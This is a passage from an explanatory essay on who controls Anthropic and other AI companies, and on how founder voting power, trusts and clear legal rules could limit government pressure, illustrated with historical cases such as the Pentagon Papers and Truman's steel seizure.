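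A government that bought 10% of Anthropic on the stock market would therefore gain very little influence through its votes. It also couldn't gain much by pressuring Amazon or Google as shareholders, though both also supply Anthropic's computing. A new demand from the Pentagon would go first to the chief executive and the board. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). But it could later replace directors whose response to the Pentagon it disliked. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

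Founders with secure voting control of their companies can risk angering a government. Katharine Graham controlled the shareholder votes at The Washington Post when she decided to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in June 1971, two days after her company had sold shares to the public. She also kept the paper on the Watergate story while its share price collapsed. At a company without a controlling owner, investors might have demanded new management.

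Anthropic's founders would also hold a smaller share of the company than of its votes. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly 10%. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and keep the same votes. A threat to the share price should then worry them less.

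But a government that wants a deal has fewer people to win over when one person controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta. In a 2024 book, Trump warned that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he did anything illegal in that year's election. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and agreed to pay $25 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought. Zuckerberg may have wanted some of this anyway, but either way Meta's other shareholders could not have outvoted him.

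The companies' answers to the Pentagon don't settle whether founder control helps a company resist the government. Google, whose two founders hold just over half the votes, and Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, but so did OpenAI, where no founder has such control. Anthropic refused, but its founders did not yet have their special share. Founder control seems to make a company's answer depend more on the character of a few people, which could make the company either very stubborn or very accommodating. It probably protects a company better from investors than from presidents.

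A second group inside the company could make a private bargain with the government harder. Anthropic's trust is a natural candidate, although being financially independent does not make it independent of the state. One trustee runs a national security think tank, and another belongs to a group of scientists who advise the government on security. The original design gave trustees advance notice of certain major board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic could also give them advance notice of government demands and publish how many it accepts each year, as internet companies already do with police requests for data.

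### What if the government ignores the rules?

One objection is that a government that wants to merge with AI companies, or to dominate them, may ignore these rules, so they would restrain only the governments that least need them. Hegseth announced his boycott of Anthropic without any law behind it. Presidents can also cancel ethics rules they made themselves. Trump made his appointees promise not to lobby their old agencies for five years, then released them from the promise on his last night in office in January 2021.

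The best reply is that rules also let everyone else know when to resist. The political scientist Barry Weingast, who co-wrote the work on open access, argued in 1997 that rulers respect limits when citizens agree on what counts as a violation and will act together against it. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, and he returned the mills the same day. He depended on thousands of officials and managers to run the mills, and to defy the court he would have had to ask them to break the law openly.

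Weingast's argument supports clear rules over ambitious ones. Once the government conceded that Hegseth's boycott had no legal basis, contractors could see that too, but the loosely worded supply-chain laws helped them much less. Rules also work better if they have taken practical effect before a crisis. A defence secretary can simply ignore a requirement to give notice, but he can't easily use a company's refusal as an excuse for a crisis when a second model is already running on his network. A president can't pressure a company through shares that the government has already sold to buy a diversified fund.

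None of these rules would have stopped Putin from taking Yukos, because the courts and officials who might have resisted already answered to him. The rules have to be passed before a leader has that much control, while both parties can imagine being the victim. Republicans worry about what Democrats would do with shares in AI companies, and Democrats worry about Trump's deals with them. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, who could veto any limit on his own power but might accept one that took effect when his successor took office.
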